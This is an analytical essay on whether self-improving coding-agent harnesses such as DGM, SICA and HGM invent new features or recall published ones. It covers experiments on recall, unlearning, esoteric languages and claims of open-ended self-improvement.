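Counting novel harness features is difficult because nobody has a complete list of the existing ones. Standard designs are better documented in computer hardware. *ArchEval* (Wang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) tested four agents on 20 hardware design problems. One problem is to design a cache replacement policy, the rule a processor uses to choose what to discard when its small, fast memory is full. A simulator runs each design and compares it with a human-made baseline.

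Each agent worked on each problem under three conditions. With full support, it received a prepared test program and could submit designs repeatedly and see their scores. In the second, it received the simulator's code and had to set up its own experiments, and the session ended after its first valid official score. In the third, it had no simulator and had to choose a design based on a description of the workload.

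Six of the problems required the agent to write code for a policy, which gave 72 designs in all. Wang and colleagues counted a design as novel only if it went beyond tuning and recombining up to three known policies. One design met this standard, produced by GPT-5.5 running in OpenAI's Codex harness on the cache problem without a simulator.

LRU, the usual baseline for this problem, discards the item the processor has gone longest without using. GPT-5.5's policy ignored recency of use. It fed memory addresses and other details of the request into a mixing function and discarded the item with the highest result, which amounts to a nearly random choice. It also tended to discard items from the same region of memory as the new item, and it protected half of the slots in certain parts of the cache.

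The policy achieved 0.91 times LRU's performance. Wang and colleagues explain that it chose almost at random, which discarded the information about recent use that makes LRU effective.

Even this one case of novelty is debatable. Random replacement is a textbook policy, and some commercial processors have used it because it is cheap to build. Designers have also long protected parts of a cache from replacement. GPT-5.5's mixing function and rules may have been new, but a stricter judge could call the design a new but poor combination of old ideas.

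The judge was a language model, Gemma 4 31B, which was also one of the four contestants and so rated its own designs. It may have missed an original mechanism or failed to recognise an obscure old one. The standard is also a little odd, since a combination of four known policies would seem to qualify as novel but a clever combination of two would not. Wang and colleagues say the judge needs further calibration and call their study preliminary.

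Each agent made only one attempt per problem and condition. If the 72 designs were independent and the labels correct, one success would be consistent with a true rate of up to about 7.5%. But the designs come from four agents and six problems, so they are not independent and the uncertainty is larger. A process that produced a new mechanism in one in 20 designs could still be very useful if tests could pick out the good ones.

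The benchmark also gave agents little reason to take risks. It scored performance, and without a simulator an agent had to commit to one design. A sensible engineer in that position would use a policy with a good record. The count measures how often agents chose to submit something new, so it may understate how often they could have done so.

Repeated feedback didn't lead to novel designs either. With full support, the agents matched or beat the baselines on average over all 20 problems, but none of their 24 policies counted as novel. Much of their work was testing familiar options. In one run, GPT-5.5 had to speed up communication between eight processors. It tried a method with fewer steps, found that it was four times slower on that network, then went back to the original method and adjusted how it divided the data. Its sixth design needed 35% fewer cycles than its first.

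Untested novelty tends to fail partly because agents can be bad at predicting how well their own designs will perform. Without a simulator, the agents' predictions had a median error of 81% to 99%. Of the 56 designs that ran and obeyed all the limits, 31 did worse than the baseline. An agent that predicts this poorly can't tell a promising new mechanism from a hopeless one, so it has to test many. SICA's agent had the same problem, but its tests were fewer and more expensive.

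### Searches that beat published results

The best evidence that language models can help produce something new comes from program search in mathematics. AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, is broadly similar to DGM. In both, a model proposes changes to a program, an automatic evaluator scores the result, and later proposals build on an archive of good programs. The main difference is that AlphaEvolve usually works on problems whose solutions a computer can check exactly.

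Its best-known result concerns the multiplication of two 4×4 matrices. The school method takes 64 multiplications of individual numbers. Volker Strassen's method of 1969, applied twice, takes 49. AlphaEvolve found a way to do it with 48 when the entries are complex numbers. A method of this kind also works on blocks of a larger matrix, so its cost grows as

n^(log₄ 48) ≈ n^2.792

instead of n^2.807 for Strassen's. Anyone can verify the new method by multiplying out the formulas, and no amount of luck on a benchmark could have produced it.

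However, a method that Shmuel Winograd published in 1968 also uses 48 multiplications, two for each of the 16 entries of the product and another 16 for shared terms. His method relies on the fact that a × b equals b × a, which holds for numbers but not for blocks of a matrix, so it can't be applied block by block to larger matrices. AlphaEvolve's result is new because it doesn't rely on this property.

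AlphaEvolve found the 48-multiplication method indirectly, by improving a program that searches for such methods by numerical optimisation. It changed the program's starting values, optimiser and measure of error. The improved program looks like a new combination of mostly familiar techniques, but running it produced a method that nobody had seen. Exact scoring made it possible to get an original result without an equally original program.

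Rediscovery was still the usual outcome. Google DeepMind tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 mathematical problems. The system matched the best known solution in about 75% of them and improved on it in about 20%. In a later study of 67 problems, Bogdan Georgiev, Javier Gómez-Serrano, Terence Tao and Adam Wagner again found that AlphaEvolve mostly recovered the best known answer and improved on it in several cases. When agents reproduce known designs, this may therefore be a normal stage of a search that sometimes improves on them.

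ArchAgent, a 2026 successor to AlphaEvolve with several of the same developers, also designs cache replacement policies, and it reported policies that beat the best published ones by up to a few per cent. Wang and colleagues compare its approach with their full-support condition, where a model searches inside a loop that people have prepared. ArchAgent may have done better because it searched more. Its searches ran for days, while ArchEval's tests had to be light enough for many agents to attempt them. ArchEval's result of one novel design in 72 is therefore poor evidence of a limit on what such a search can find.

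These successes also don't show how much the evolutionary loop adds to the model. Gideoni and colleagues found that independent sampling matched a similar system on several mathematical problems, which suggests that some new results may need only a capable model, many tries and a reliable test. A new result that passes an exact test still counts as new, whichever method produced it.

### Whether harness design offers similar feedback

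In problems like matrix multiplication, a score can show that a method is new as well as better, because a correct method that uses fewer multiplications than the published record can't have been published already. A harness's benchmark score can't show that its features are new. An agent may set a record on Polyglot by combining an old feature with a newer model, and no table lists the best known file editors to compare a new one against.

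They serve the first purpose only roughly. In He's analysis, a typical DGM edit changed the outcome of about 13 of 58 tasks. If that rate is typical, the standard error of the measured change on n tasks is about

√(0.22 / n)

Measuring a true gain of two percentage points at twice its standard error would take about 2,200 tasks, and DGM tested each agent on at most 200. By contrast, a computer needs only a fraction of a second to check a proposed method for multiplying small matrices.

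This noise would put a new mechanism at the greatest disadvantage, because its first version is likely to have faults, as agent 6's editor did, and may bring only a small gain or none. A familiar feature comes in a form that people have already debugged, so when tests are few and noisy, it has a much better chance of showing its value before the budget runs out.

Some parts of a harness can be scored precisely, but precise scoring is not enough to produce a new mechanism. SICA's symbol-location test had exact answers, yet the agent built only a syntax-tree locator, which is a standard technique. The test was partly at fault, as Robeyns and colleagues blame the low scores on poor data, since some of the names belonged to external libraries that weren't installed. Programmers had also been working on symbol location for decades, which left little room for a better idea.

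Patch ranking may offer more room for new features. Researchers could store thousands of candidate patches with their hidden test results, then run a search that changes only the program that chooses among them. They could test each new version without making new attempts at the tasks, and any program that picked more working patches than the published methods would be a measurable advance. The search could still overfit the stored patches, so researchers would have to confirm the gain on a second set that the search had not used.

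## Experiments that could tell recall from discovery

The published runs of DGM and SICA don't show where a feature came from, because the benchmark scores, the model's knowledge and the hints in the set-up were all present at once. An experiment could remove or change one of these and check whether the feature still appears. The table lists five such experiments and the result each view predicts.

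| Design | If search finds the features | If the model recalls them | If the task and set-up leave few alternatives | Main confound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Ask the model once for improvements, without feedback | Few of the features that a full run adds | Most of them, even if the prompt says little about the seed agent | Most of them, but fewer if the prompt leaves out the seed and the task | The prompt may give the answers away |
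| 2. Keep the proposals but select at random | Useful features get lost among useless ones | The same features keep appearing, often in faulty versions | The same features keep appearing while the prompt and seed stay the same | Discarding broken agents is also selection |
| 3. Search the model's training data for each feature | Some features have no source and appear only after feedback | Every feature has a source, often with the same arbitrary details | Features appear about equally often with or without a source | The model may not have used the source |
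| 4. Use a model that never learned the designs, or has lost them | The features return after more trial and feedback | The features rarely return | The features return quickly if the task or a hint calls for them | Some knowledge may remain, or the model may be too weak |
| 5. Use an environment where the usual tools do harm and an unusual one helps | The agent drops the usual tools after bad scores and finds the unusual one | The agent keeps proposing the usual tools | The tools change with the environment | The instructions may reveal the unusual tool |

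No single experiment can distinguish between all three views. Random selection, for instance, tests only the search view because it leaves both the model's knowledge and the hints in place. As far as is known, nobody has run any of the five experiments in full on a self-improving coding agent. The closest studies mostly concern algorithms, tests or ordinary programs rather than harnesses.

### A single request without feedback

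In the first design, the experimenter shows the model the seed agent's code, but no logs or scores, and asks for 20 improvements. Judges then count how many features from a full run appear in the list. They need strict rules for what counts as the same feature, because an idea like "better file handling" could match many different features. *How Do Coding-Agent Harnesses Self-Evolve?* (2026), an empirical study, comes with a public codebook and labelled harness changes that could serve as a starting point for these rules.

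As a hypothetical example, suppose a codebook lists 40 possible features, a full run adds 10 of them, and the model's list covers 20. A random choice of 20 features from the codebook would include 5 of the 10 added features on average.

If the model's list matches 9 of the 10, luck is an unlikely explanation, since a random list would do this well only about 0.4% of the time. The model could name nine of the features before it had any feedback, so the run didn't discover those nine ideas, though it may have found versions of them that worked. The missing feature could account for more than a tenth of the gain. If the run gained 30 percentage points and 20 of them disappeared when the experimenter removed that one feature, much of the gain would be due to search.

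An overlap of 9 in 10 could come from recall or from the influence of the set-up. To tell which, the experimenter could repeat the request without the seed's code and ask only how to improve a coding agent. If the overlap fell to 4, the seed had probably supplied the other five ideas. If it stayed at 9, recall would be the more likely source, although a model could also work out some features by reasoning about the task.

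An overlap of 3 in 10, which is no better than chance, wouldn't prove that the run discovered the other seven features, because a single list contains only the ideas that come up most readily. A feature with a 3% chance of appearing on any one list has a 91% chance of appearing on at least one of 80. The experimenter should therefore also request 80 separate lists, one for each iteration of a DGM run.

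Another version of the test would add the log of one failed task to the prompt. If this raised the overlap from 3 to 9, the recall view would be right that the model needed only to see the problem to know the fix. Discovery would best explain features that never appeared in response to any of these prompts but did appear after several rounds of edits and tests, especially in more than one run. With only ten features, the 95% confidence intervals for the two results, about 60% to 98% and 11% to 60%, overlap slightly.

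In the closest existing study, by El and colleagues, GPT-4o designed agents about equally well with and without seeing its own best earlier designs. The share of questions that at least one agent in a run could answer was highest when GPT-4o saw none of its earlier designs, so working without them didn't narrow the range of useful agents. But the study compared scores and answers rather than features, and GPT-4o still saw seven human designs when it saw none of its own.

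Starting from a sparse seed harness would make the test cleaner. In *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol started from a 49-line harness. In one run, the harness grew to 430 lines in the first stage and 524 in the second. It gained a limit on the length of tool output, a way to condense the conversation, an independent review and, later, a budget for visual inspection. The first three are familiar from older harnesses, so a single request might well produce them. The visual budget looks more specific to the tasks in that run, so it would be the most informative of the four to look for.

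### Random selection

The second design leaves the proposal step unchanged but ignores scores when choosing which agents to build on. Selection is hard to isolate in practice because each proposal depends on its parent's code, so choosing different parents soon changes the proposals too. The experimenter could avoid this by collecting a large batch of edits to the same seed, then picking some by score and some at random.

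A run of many generations also needs a rule to exclude broken agents. DGM admits only children that can still edit code, and without this filter a random search would soon fill up with agents that can't continue. But the filter may favour reliable file editors, so a fair comparison would keep it in both runs and change only the use of benchmark scores.

DGM's control run without an archive comes close to such a test, since it kept each working child agent regardless of its score. But the run also prevented branching from older agents, and Zhang and colleagues report its scores, not the features its agents added.

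In an easier test, researchers could label every proposal in DGM's published records and compare a feature's share of all proposals with its share of the edits that led to the best agents. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 15% of all proposals concerned partial editing. If 45% of the edits behind the best agents did too, selection strongly favoured that feature. If the figure was also about 15%, the feature recurs because the models keep proposing it. Researchers should count an inherited edit only once, or a single ancestor that succeeded by chance could dominate the result. Nobody seems to have published such a count.

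The closest match from another field is *EvoOtter* (2026), an evolutionary system that writes tests to reproduce reported bugs. It succeeded on 79 of 162 older problems with random selection, on 78 with a strategy based on mutation and on 74 with one that used a language model. The choice of strategy therefore made little difference, as these gaps are well within chance. All three did better on 227 problems dated after the release of the system's model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, so there is no sign that they depended on memorised solutions, although the newer problems may have been easier. Selection also has more time to matter in a harness, which builds up over dozens of edits and is far larger than a test for one bug.

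### Tracing features to the training data

The third design needs a model with open training data, such as the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo models. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that finds passages in such a model's output that occur word for word in its trillions of training tokens. Researchers could then run a self-improving agent on an OLMo model and check each new tool the agent writes for names and phrases from published harnesses.

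Exact matches are most useful for arbitrary details such as parameter names. A search for `old_str` may find many copies of one editor but miss a description of the same function in other words. Researchers would also have to search for such descriptions and read the results.

Even a perfect search of the training data would show only that the model could have recalled a feature. If models recall features, they should propose a feature more often when more training documents describe it. But we would expect the same pattern if the task itself led models to these features, because people write more about tools that work. The better test is to train two copies of a model, one with the documents about harnesses and one without, and run the same self-improvement loop with each. Training a capable model twice is expensive, and a small model might break its own code too often for the loop to make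 progress.

An easier check is to disguise the material. In *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026), coding agents had to get ten old software packages running again. The packages predated the models' training cutoffs, so the models might have memorised working versions. The experimenters renamed packages, functions, arguments and files, and removed references to the related papers. The agents' code then resembled the originals much less, with similarity scores between 0.03 and 0.44, but no model's pass rate fell. The agents could evidently succeed without reproducing the original code, although the number of runs was small.

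Experimenters could easily disguise DGM's seed in the same way, by rewriting Anthropic's tool descriptions and renaming the commands, and then run the loop again. If the new editor still used `old_str` and `new_str`, the names must have come from the models, since the seed would no longer resemble Anthropic's tool. If a partial editor appeared under other names, the function wouldn't depend on memory of that one tool, but the model could still have recalled the general idea.

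### Models with only old knowledge

The fourth design removes the model's knowledge of human-designed harnesses. Telling a modern model to forget them isn't enough. *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?* (2025) found that prompting a model to write as if from an earlier time didn't give convincing results, and concluded that only training on texts from the period guarantees a model free of later ideas.

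Several groups have now trained such models. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes the largest one its developers know of, which has 13 billion parameters and was trained on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931. The developers showed models of this kind a few Python functions as examples and gave them 100 tries at each problem in a basic programming test. The models solved a few problems, but every correct solution was either a single line or a small change to one of the examples. One model turned a function that encodes a message into one that decodes it by changing a plus sign to a minus.

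This is generalisation to something the texts couldn't have described, but it's far from designing a harness. In *talkie-1930-coder*, ricdomolm trained the model further on 100,000 recorded sessions of agents fixing software. It then solved 4.48% of 446 SWE-bench Verified tasks on average, compared with 5.75% for a similar model first trained on the web. The small gap suggests that old texts are nearly as good a foundation at this level of skill. But the sessions also exposed the model to modern code and the working habits of modern agents, so it no longer meets the conditions of the test.

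Knowledge can also leak in by accident. Levine and colleagues filtered their texts for anachronisms, but talkie still contains information about the United Nations and the division of Germany. They also used two Claude models to train it for conversation, which influenced its style. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) checks for leaks with 2,344 dated events, by asking a model about each event and measuring the probability the model assigns to the event's description. The same checks could test for harness knowledge, using descriptions of Aider, Reflexion and SWE-agent.

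The choice of exercises can also convey knowledge. *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6* describes a model trained on texts from before 1900 and then rewarded for reasoning about observations that the physics in those texts can't explain, such as the photoelectric effect. People chose those observations with hindsight. DGM's designers may have given similar help when they told o1 that the agent should write its own tests.

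For harness design, a training cutoff at the end of 2022 would be far more useful than one in 1930. A model with the 2022 cutoff would know Python, Unix and ordinary text editors, but none of the coding harnesses. Older open models come close to this. The main training data for Meta's Llama 2 ends in September 2022, but some of the data used in its later training dates from 2023, and the model would probably struggle to edit its own harness. Nobody is known to have trained a strong coding model with a 2022 cutoff for this purpose.

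### Removing an algorithm and testing for reinvention

Researchers can also remove a model's knowledge of a design after training, which is called unlearning. Zhao, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Reinvent Foundational Algorithms?*, did this for 20 well-known algorithms, one at a time, in three open models. To remove an algorithm, they rewarded the model for readable answers that revealed nothing about it. They then gave the model a programming problem with a time limit suited to that algorithm, along with a way to run code and feedback on failed solutions. Each model had 128 attempts per algorithm at each of three levels of help. The table shows the average share of successful attempts.

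| Model | No hint | General hint | Step-by-step hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 30.1% | 38.8% | 72.5% |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 6.6% | 13.3% | 46.6% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 35.2% | 40.5% | 73.2% |

Without hints, 9 of the 20 algorithms were never recovered by any model, although the two stronger models had solved almost all of the problems before the removal. The recovered algorithms tended to be simple. For example, Qwen3-4B-Thinking recovered Dijkstra's shortest-path algorithm in 55.5% of attempts.

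Feedback on its failures made Qwen3-4B-Thinking succeed more often but did not help it recover any additional algorithms. It succeeded in 20.5% of attempts without feedback, 30.1% with its own comments and 36.6% with comments from a stronger model, but recovered half of the algorithms in all three cases. This is roughly what a critic of the search view would expect.

Unlearning can spoil the test by removing too little or too much. If some knowledge remains, a model that recovers the algorithm may be recalling it. Qwen3-4B-Thinking still revealed some knowledge of Dijkstra's algorithm in its answers to 28% of the test questions about it. If unlearning removes too much, a failure may only reflect damage to the model. Gemma's score on a mathematics competition fell from 82.2% to 45.6% after Zhao and colleagues removed a method for reversing a text transformation, and to 53.3% after they removed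 the Hungarian algorithm for assignment problems. Damage can't explain every failure, because Qwen3-4B-Thinking kept nearly all of its mathematical ability after the same removals and still failed to recover either algorithm.

Zhao and colleagues also ran a test that left the models unchanged but prevented them from writing an algorithm's name. Average success fell by 23.2 percentage points, while the share of algorithms that a model recovered at least once fell only from 98.8% to 92.5%. The names seem to help models retrieve what they know. Renaming did no harm in the revival experiment, perhaps because those agents could see the old code. Experimenters could block names such as `str_replace` in the same way and see whether an agent still built the editor.

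Removing a model's knowledge of a harness feature would be harder than removing its knowledge of an algorithm. Knowledge of partial editing is spread across material on text editors, `sed`, patches and version control, and a model that had lost all of it could hardly program. Patch ranking or the repository map would be better targets because fewer documents describe them. The models in the study were much smaller than those used in DGM, so their failures don't show what a stronger model could reinvent. Nobody is known to have removed knowledge of a harness feature from a model and then run that model in a self-improvement loop.

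### Unfamiliar programming languages

Experimenters can also choose tasks for which a model's existing knowledge is of little use, rather than removing that knowledge. *EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) sets 80 short programming problems in esoteric languages, which people invent mostly as jokes or puzzles. Brainfuck has only eight commands, and programs in Shakespeare read like plays. GitHub had 684,596 projects labelled as Python but only 2,028 for Brainfuck, 86 for Befunge-98 and 11 for Shakespeare. The best models solved all 80 problems in Python and JavaScript, but no more than about 11% in any esoteric language, even with the language's documentation and up to five rounds of feedback.

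The results changed when models could work as coding agents. In *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages*, Sharma, Thorat and Chopra (2026) let models edit files, run programs any number of times and keep their files from one problem to the next. The models could submit three solutions per problem for hidden tests. The table compares two models on the same 80 problems, first with up to five rounds of feedback on a single program and then as agents.

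| Language | GPT-5.4, five rounds | GPT-5.4, agent | Kimi K2.5, five rounds | Kimi K2.5, agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brainfuck | 6.2% | 98.8% | 0% | 5.0% |
| Befunge-98 | 11.2% | 100% | 0% | 6.3% |
| Whitespace | 0% | 100% | 0% | 31.3% |
| Shakespeare | 2.5% | 100% | 1.2% | 2.5% |

This is strong evidence that GPT-5.4, given good tools, can use trial and feedback to write programs it couldn't write from training alone. Kimi K2.5 had the same opportunities but gained much less.

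The strongest agents often stopped writing Brainfuck and Befunge-98 by hand and instead wrote Python programs that generated the code, although the prompt never suggested this. On one problem, Claude Opus 4.6 submitted a handwritten Brainfuck program of 1,884 bytes, which failed. It then wrote a generator whose 24,500-byte output passed all the tests. When the experimenters banned generators, Opus solved 27 Brainfuck problems instead of 64, and GPT-5.4 solved 29 instead of 79.

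The idea of a generator was not new. Compilers also translate one language into another, and people had written Brainfuck generators long before. As with the editors of DGM's agents 6 and 24, the idea alone was not enough, and the difficult part was building a generator that worked. Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved 12 Brainfuck problems with or without a written description of the strategy, but it solved 64 with a library of helper code, without solutions to the problems, taken from the stronger agents' work. GPT-5.4 mini went from 5 to 8 with the description and to 53 with the library.

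These agents built helper programs, but they didn't edit their own harnesses, and no selection took place between versions. *One Recipe, Many Harnesses* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to harness design. It ran the same self-improvement procedure with eight programming languages and three models. The resulting harnesses shared a core that transferred between settings, but other parts were specific to one language and its tools and had to evolve there. The study concludes that the language's demands and the model's weaknesses both shape a harness. This supports the task view, but all eight languages are in wide use, so the models could have recalled what each one needs.

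A full version of the fifth design could use Befunge-98, a language in which the usual partial editor breaks programs. A Befunge program is a grid of characters that can execute vertically as well as horizontally. If an editor replaces text with something longer, the rest of the line moves to the right, which breaks the vertical paths through it. A tool that overwrites a rectangle of characters without moving anything else would work much better. The experimenter could start DGM with an ordinary text-replacement editor and see whether its descendants drop that editor.

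Strong agents might avoid the problem by writing Python that generates the whole program, so the experimenter would have to forbid code generators. Some programmers' editors can already overwrite rectangles, so an agent that built such a tool could still be recalling it. A stricter test would use a language invented for the experiment, with rules that call for a tool no editor has. Nobody is known to have run a self-improving coding agent in either kind of language.

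## What the answer means for claims of open-ended self-improvement

Zhang and colleagues call DGM a step toward AI that gathers its own stepping stones along "a path that unfolds into endless innovation". An open-ended process keeps producing new and useful things without a built-in end point. If DGM mostly adds features that people had already published, whether it counts as open-ended depends heavily on who those features must be new to.

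### New to the system, old to the observer

Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, define open-endedness relative to an observer. A system produces a series of artifacts, such as successive versions of an agent. The observer studies the first t of them and tries to predict a later one, number T. If ℓ(t, T) is the error of that prediction and E an average over chance, the system is open-ended for this observer when it meets two conditions:

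- Novelty: there is always a less predictable artifact further ahead. For every t and every T > t, some T′ > T has E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)].
- Learnability: seeing more of the series makes any later artifact easier to predict. Whenever t < t′ < T, E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)].

A television that shows random noise fails the novelty condition, because an observer who has learned the statistics of the noise has nothing left to learn. If someone keeps switching the television to arbitrary new kinds of noise, it fails the learnability condition, because having seen the earlier kinds doesn't help the observer predict the next.

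The same system can be open-ended for one observer and not for another. Hughes and colleagues imagine an oracle who knows the perfect strategy for Go. AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, produces strategies that human experts find novel but this oracle never would. A programmer who has read about SWE-agent and Agentless is in a similar position with DGM. Suppose this programmer knows 40 harness features and considers each equally likely to be DGM's next addition. Each feature then has a surprise of log₂ 40, or about 5.3 bits. As long as the additions come from this list, their surprise never rises, so DGM fails the novelty condition for this programmer. Someone who had never seen a coding agent might find the same additions surprising.

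Hughes and colleagues also allow a system to be its own observer. A partial editor was new to DGM's archive, but if the observer includes the language model, and the model learned about such editors in training, the editor wasn't new even to the system.

A system can also be open-ended for a limited time. AdA, an agent that DeepMind trained on billions of possible tasks in a simulated 3D world, kept gaining new abilities for about a month before the novelty levelled off. Hughes and colleagues call such a system finitely open-ended. DGM might meet that description over 80 iterations for a suitable observer, but that would be a much smaller claim than endless innovation.

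### What is open-ended about DGM

Zhang and colleagues cite this definition, but in their experiments "open-ended" describes the search method. The search never permanently rules out a branch, but it could still produce only familiar features. The experiments measure benchmark scores, and we can't tell from those scores whether an informed observer would keep being surprised.

The benchmark also gives DGM an end point. No agent can score above 100%, and DGM's rule for choosing parents excludes any agent with a perfect score, so the run would stop if every agent in the archive had one. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge the restriction and suggest letting the tasks evolve along with the agents, which would free self-improvement from a single objective, "as in true open-ended processes". Their stronger wording is therefore better read as describing what they hope later systems will do, not what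 DGM has done.

### The ceiling argument

On the recall view, a model proposes only designs it has learned from people, so selection can only pick the best of them. If people have also tried the best combinations of these designs, the gains should stop near the score of the best published harness with the same model, a limit that would not apply to an agent that discovers new designs.

DGM's SWE-bench result fits the prediction closely. Its best agent solved 50.0% of the 200 tasks. OpenHands, the best open-source agent whose results the SWE-bench team had reproduced, solved 51.0% with the same Claude model. The gap could easily be due to chance. If the two agents had different outcomes on 40 tasks, for example, its standard error would be about three percentage points. DGM also fell short of the best closed-source systems, whose designs a model could hardly have recalled, although some of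 those systems may have used other models or more computing power.

But a limit set by the model would look much the same. Anthropic's minimal harness had scored 49% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New) on the full SWE-bench Verified. Three harnesses of very different complexity thus scored within two points of one another, which suggests that the model could solve about half of these problems in any reasonable harness. DGM's best harness scored 59.5% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and no further changes.

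The run may also have ended too early. One ancestor of the best agent dates from iteration 56, so the best agent appeared in the last 24 of the 80 iterations. Zhang and colleagues consider it an open question whether a longer run would have overtaken the closed-source systems.

A fairer test would give the search a stronger model and far more iterations. It would then compare the resulting harness with the best published one on new tasks, using the same model and the same budget per task. If the resulting harness kept a clear lead, that would be evidence against the ceiling. The model's limits could still explain a tie, unless some other harness did better with that model.

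DGM's best agent scored far above Aider on Polyglot, but this is a weaker counterexample than it seems, because Aider was tested under rules it hadn't been developed for. Its developer had tested it against this benchmark for over a year, but the usual rules let an agent see the results of the hidden tests once and try again. Zhang and colleagues allowed no such feedback, and DGM's agent had evolved without it. Zhang and colleagues also chose Aider as a representative agent, not as the best one available.

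### The claim of human-level design

*Huxley-Gödel Machine* reports that its system, HGM, outperformed earlier self-improving coding agents on SWE-bench Verified and Polyglot while using less processor time. HGM evolved an agent on SWE-bench Verified with GPT-5 mini. The paper calls that agent's performance human-level because, when tested on SWE-bench Lite with the larger GPT-5, it matched the best officially checked results of human-engineered agents.

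"Human-level" here compares the harness with human-designed harnesses, not the agent with human programmers. The test is stricter than DGM's because both the model and the benchmark changed after the search. However, a leaderboard score reflects both the harness and the model, so a tie shows that two harnesses are equally good only if they used the same model. The result fits the ceiling argument, since HGM, like DGM, matched human designs without clearly surpassing them, but a search with GPT-5 itself might have produced a better harness.

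HGM also has a theoretical argument. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026), a paper on evolving harnesses for particular tasks, calls the measure that HGM uses to choose parents clade-level metaproductivity. The KAUST team proves that, under certain assumptions, knowing this measure perfectly would be enough to simulate a Gödel machine. Schmidhuber's original proposal, *Goedel Machines*, describes programs that can rewrite themselves "without essential limits apart from the limits of computability".

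The theorem doesn't remove the ceiling, because it concerns the choice between possible edits, and the ideas for those edits still have to come from the model. A better choice of parents makes good use of those ideas, but HGM has to estimate the measure from the few descendants it has the resources to test.

### Combining known parts

Even if a model recalls every part of a harness, it could keep combining the parts in new ways. Twenty optional features can be combined in 2²⁰, or about a million, ways, and testing them all would cost around $290 million at the price of one DGM iteration each. Hughes and colleagues argue that a model trained on fixed data can't be open-ended for an observer who can model that data, but that it might recombine concepts in an open-ended way if something outside the model checks the results. A benchmark can serve as that check. AlphaEvolve's new matrix multiplication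 method came from a program that recombined mostly familiar techniques.

A huge number of combinations isn't enough to meet the novelty condition. If an observer knows the 20 features and considers every set equally likely, each set has 20 bits of surprise, so the last is no more novel than the first. To meet the condition, some combinations must become building blocks for designs that the observer couldn't have listed at the start. DGM's memory of earlier patches is a small example, because it built on DGM's ability to produce several patches. But the best SWE-bench agent's six additions are too few to show whether such steps would continue, and they led to a design that people already had.

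### Rediscovery as a test

Researchers often test a new method on problems with known answers, and by that standard rediscovery is a good sign. If a search couldn't find a partial editor when its seed plainly needed one, it probably wouldn't find anything better. AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's 2017 Go program, rediscovered many of human players' standard opening sequences and later played others more often.

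AlphaGo Zero learned only from games against itself, so it couldn't have copied its openings from human players. DGM's models, o1 and Claude, were trained on a lot of text about programming tools, and DGM's prompt and seed also contained hints. Rediscovery therefore shows that DGM can turn an available idea into working code and keep the better version, but it is much weaker evidence that the same search could find a feature nobody has described.

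### What a better model adds

Any ceiling also moves when the model changes. A newer model may write better code, propose better changes and have training data that covers harnesses its predecessor's data couldn't have included. *Self-Improvement Memory Enables Continual Recursive Self-Improvement* (Yu, Xia and colleagues, 2026) evolved harnesses for four generations of Google's Gemini models. It held out about half of the 89 command-line tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.1 from the search and tested the harnesses on them. The runs in the last row of the table also used a record of past edits, with the reason for each edit and its effect. From the second generation on, those runs inherited both the record and the harness from the previous model.

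| Harness | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Gemini 3.8 Flash | Gemini 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed | 17.8% | 70.2% | 87.2% | 89.7% |
| Evolved from the seed | 21.4% | 73.3% | 88.9% | 95.6% |
| Evolved with a record of past edits | 22.4% | 76.8% | 90.5% | 94.8% |

Each new model did better in the seed harness than the previous model did in a harness evolved from that seed. Switching from 2.5 Flash to 3.5 Flash added 52 points, while evolution had added about four. But Gemini 4 Argon, the last model, gained only 2.5 points over its predecessor in the seed harness and then 5.9 from evolution. Each result comes from a single run, and 5.9 points is less than three tasks, so this last gain may be partly due to chance.

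The advantage of new models is a good reason to doubt that harness evolution must soon stop, but it does little to show that DGM itself is open-ended, because DGM doesn't train its model. Zhang and colleagues leave that for future work. If progress depends on new models, the open-ended process includes the companies that train them and the people who publish the designs they learn from. Future models may also learn from harnesses that agents have evolved, so a later agent could recall a design that an earlier agent discovered.

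Harness gains don't always carry over to a new model. When Yu and colleagues evolved harnesses with Claude Opus 5.5 and then ran them with Gemini 3.8 Flash, the harnesses did worse than Gemini's seed harness in all four domains tested. On office and legal work, for instance, the evolved harness scored 68.4 and the seed harness 73.9. Further evolution with the record of past edits raised the score to 84.8, compared with 73.4 without the record. The record can therefore help a later search even when the evolved code initially lowers performance.

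### The same budget spent on more attempts

Results from 2026 raise a more basic doubt about whether evolving a harness is the best use of computing power. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out that earlier studies hadn't compared evolution with making more attempts at each task. They gave every method a budget of five rounds on Terminal-Bench 2.1, starting from a harness with only a shell. For evolution they used Agentic Harness Engineering (AHE), which normally also searches outside sources for harnesses suited to the benchmark. They disabled that search so that borrowed designs couldn't explain any improvement.

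The table gives averages over Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 mini. In the middle column, the agents had no access to the hidden tests and had to submit one answer. In the last column, they received the test results after each attempt, and a task counted as solved if any attempt passed.

| Use of the budget | Without tests | With tests |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt in the initial harness | 68.2% | 67.6% |
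| Five separate attempts | 72.3% | 82.0% |
| Five attempts, each building on the last | 69.3% | 87.1% |
| One evolving harness for all tasks | 67.4% | 79.0% |
| A separate evolving harness for each task | 71.8% | 85.6% |

Repeated attempts in the unchanged harness did best in both columns. With the tests available, the shared evolving harness solved 79.0% of the tasks at least once. Its average success rate on a single attempt rose only from 67.6% to 69.7%, so most of its apparent gain came from having five attempts at each task.

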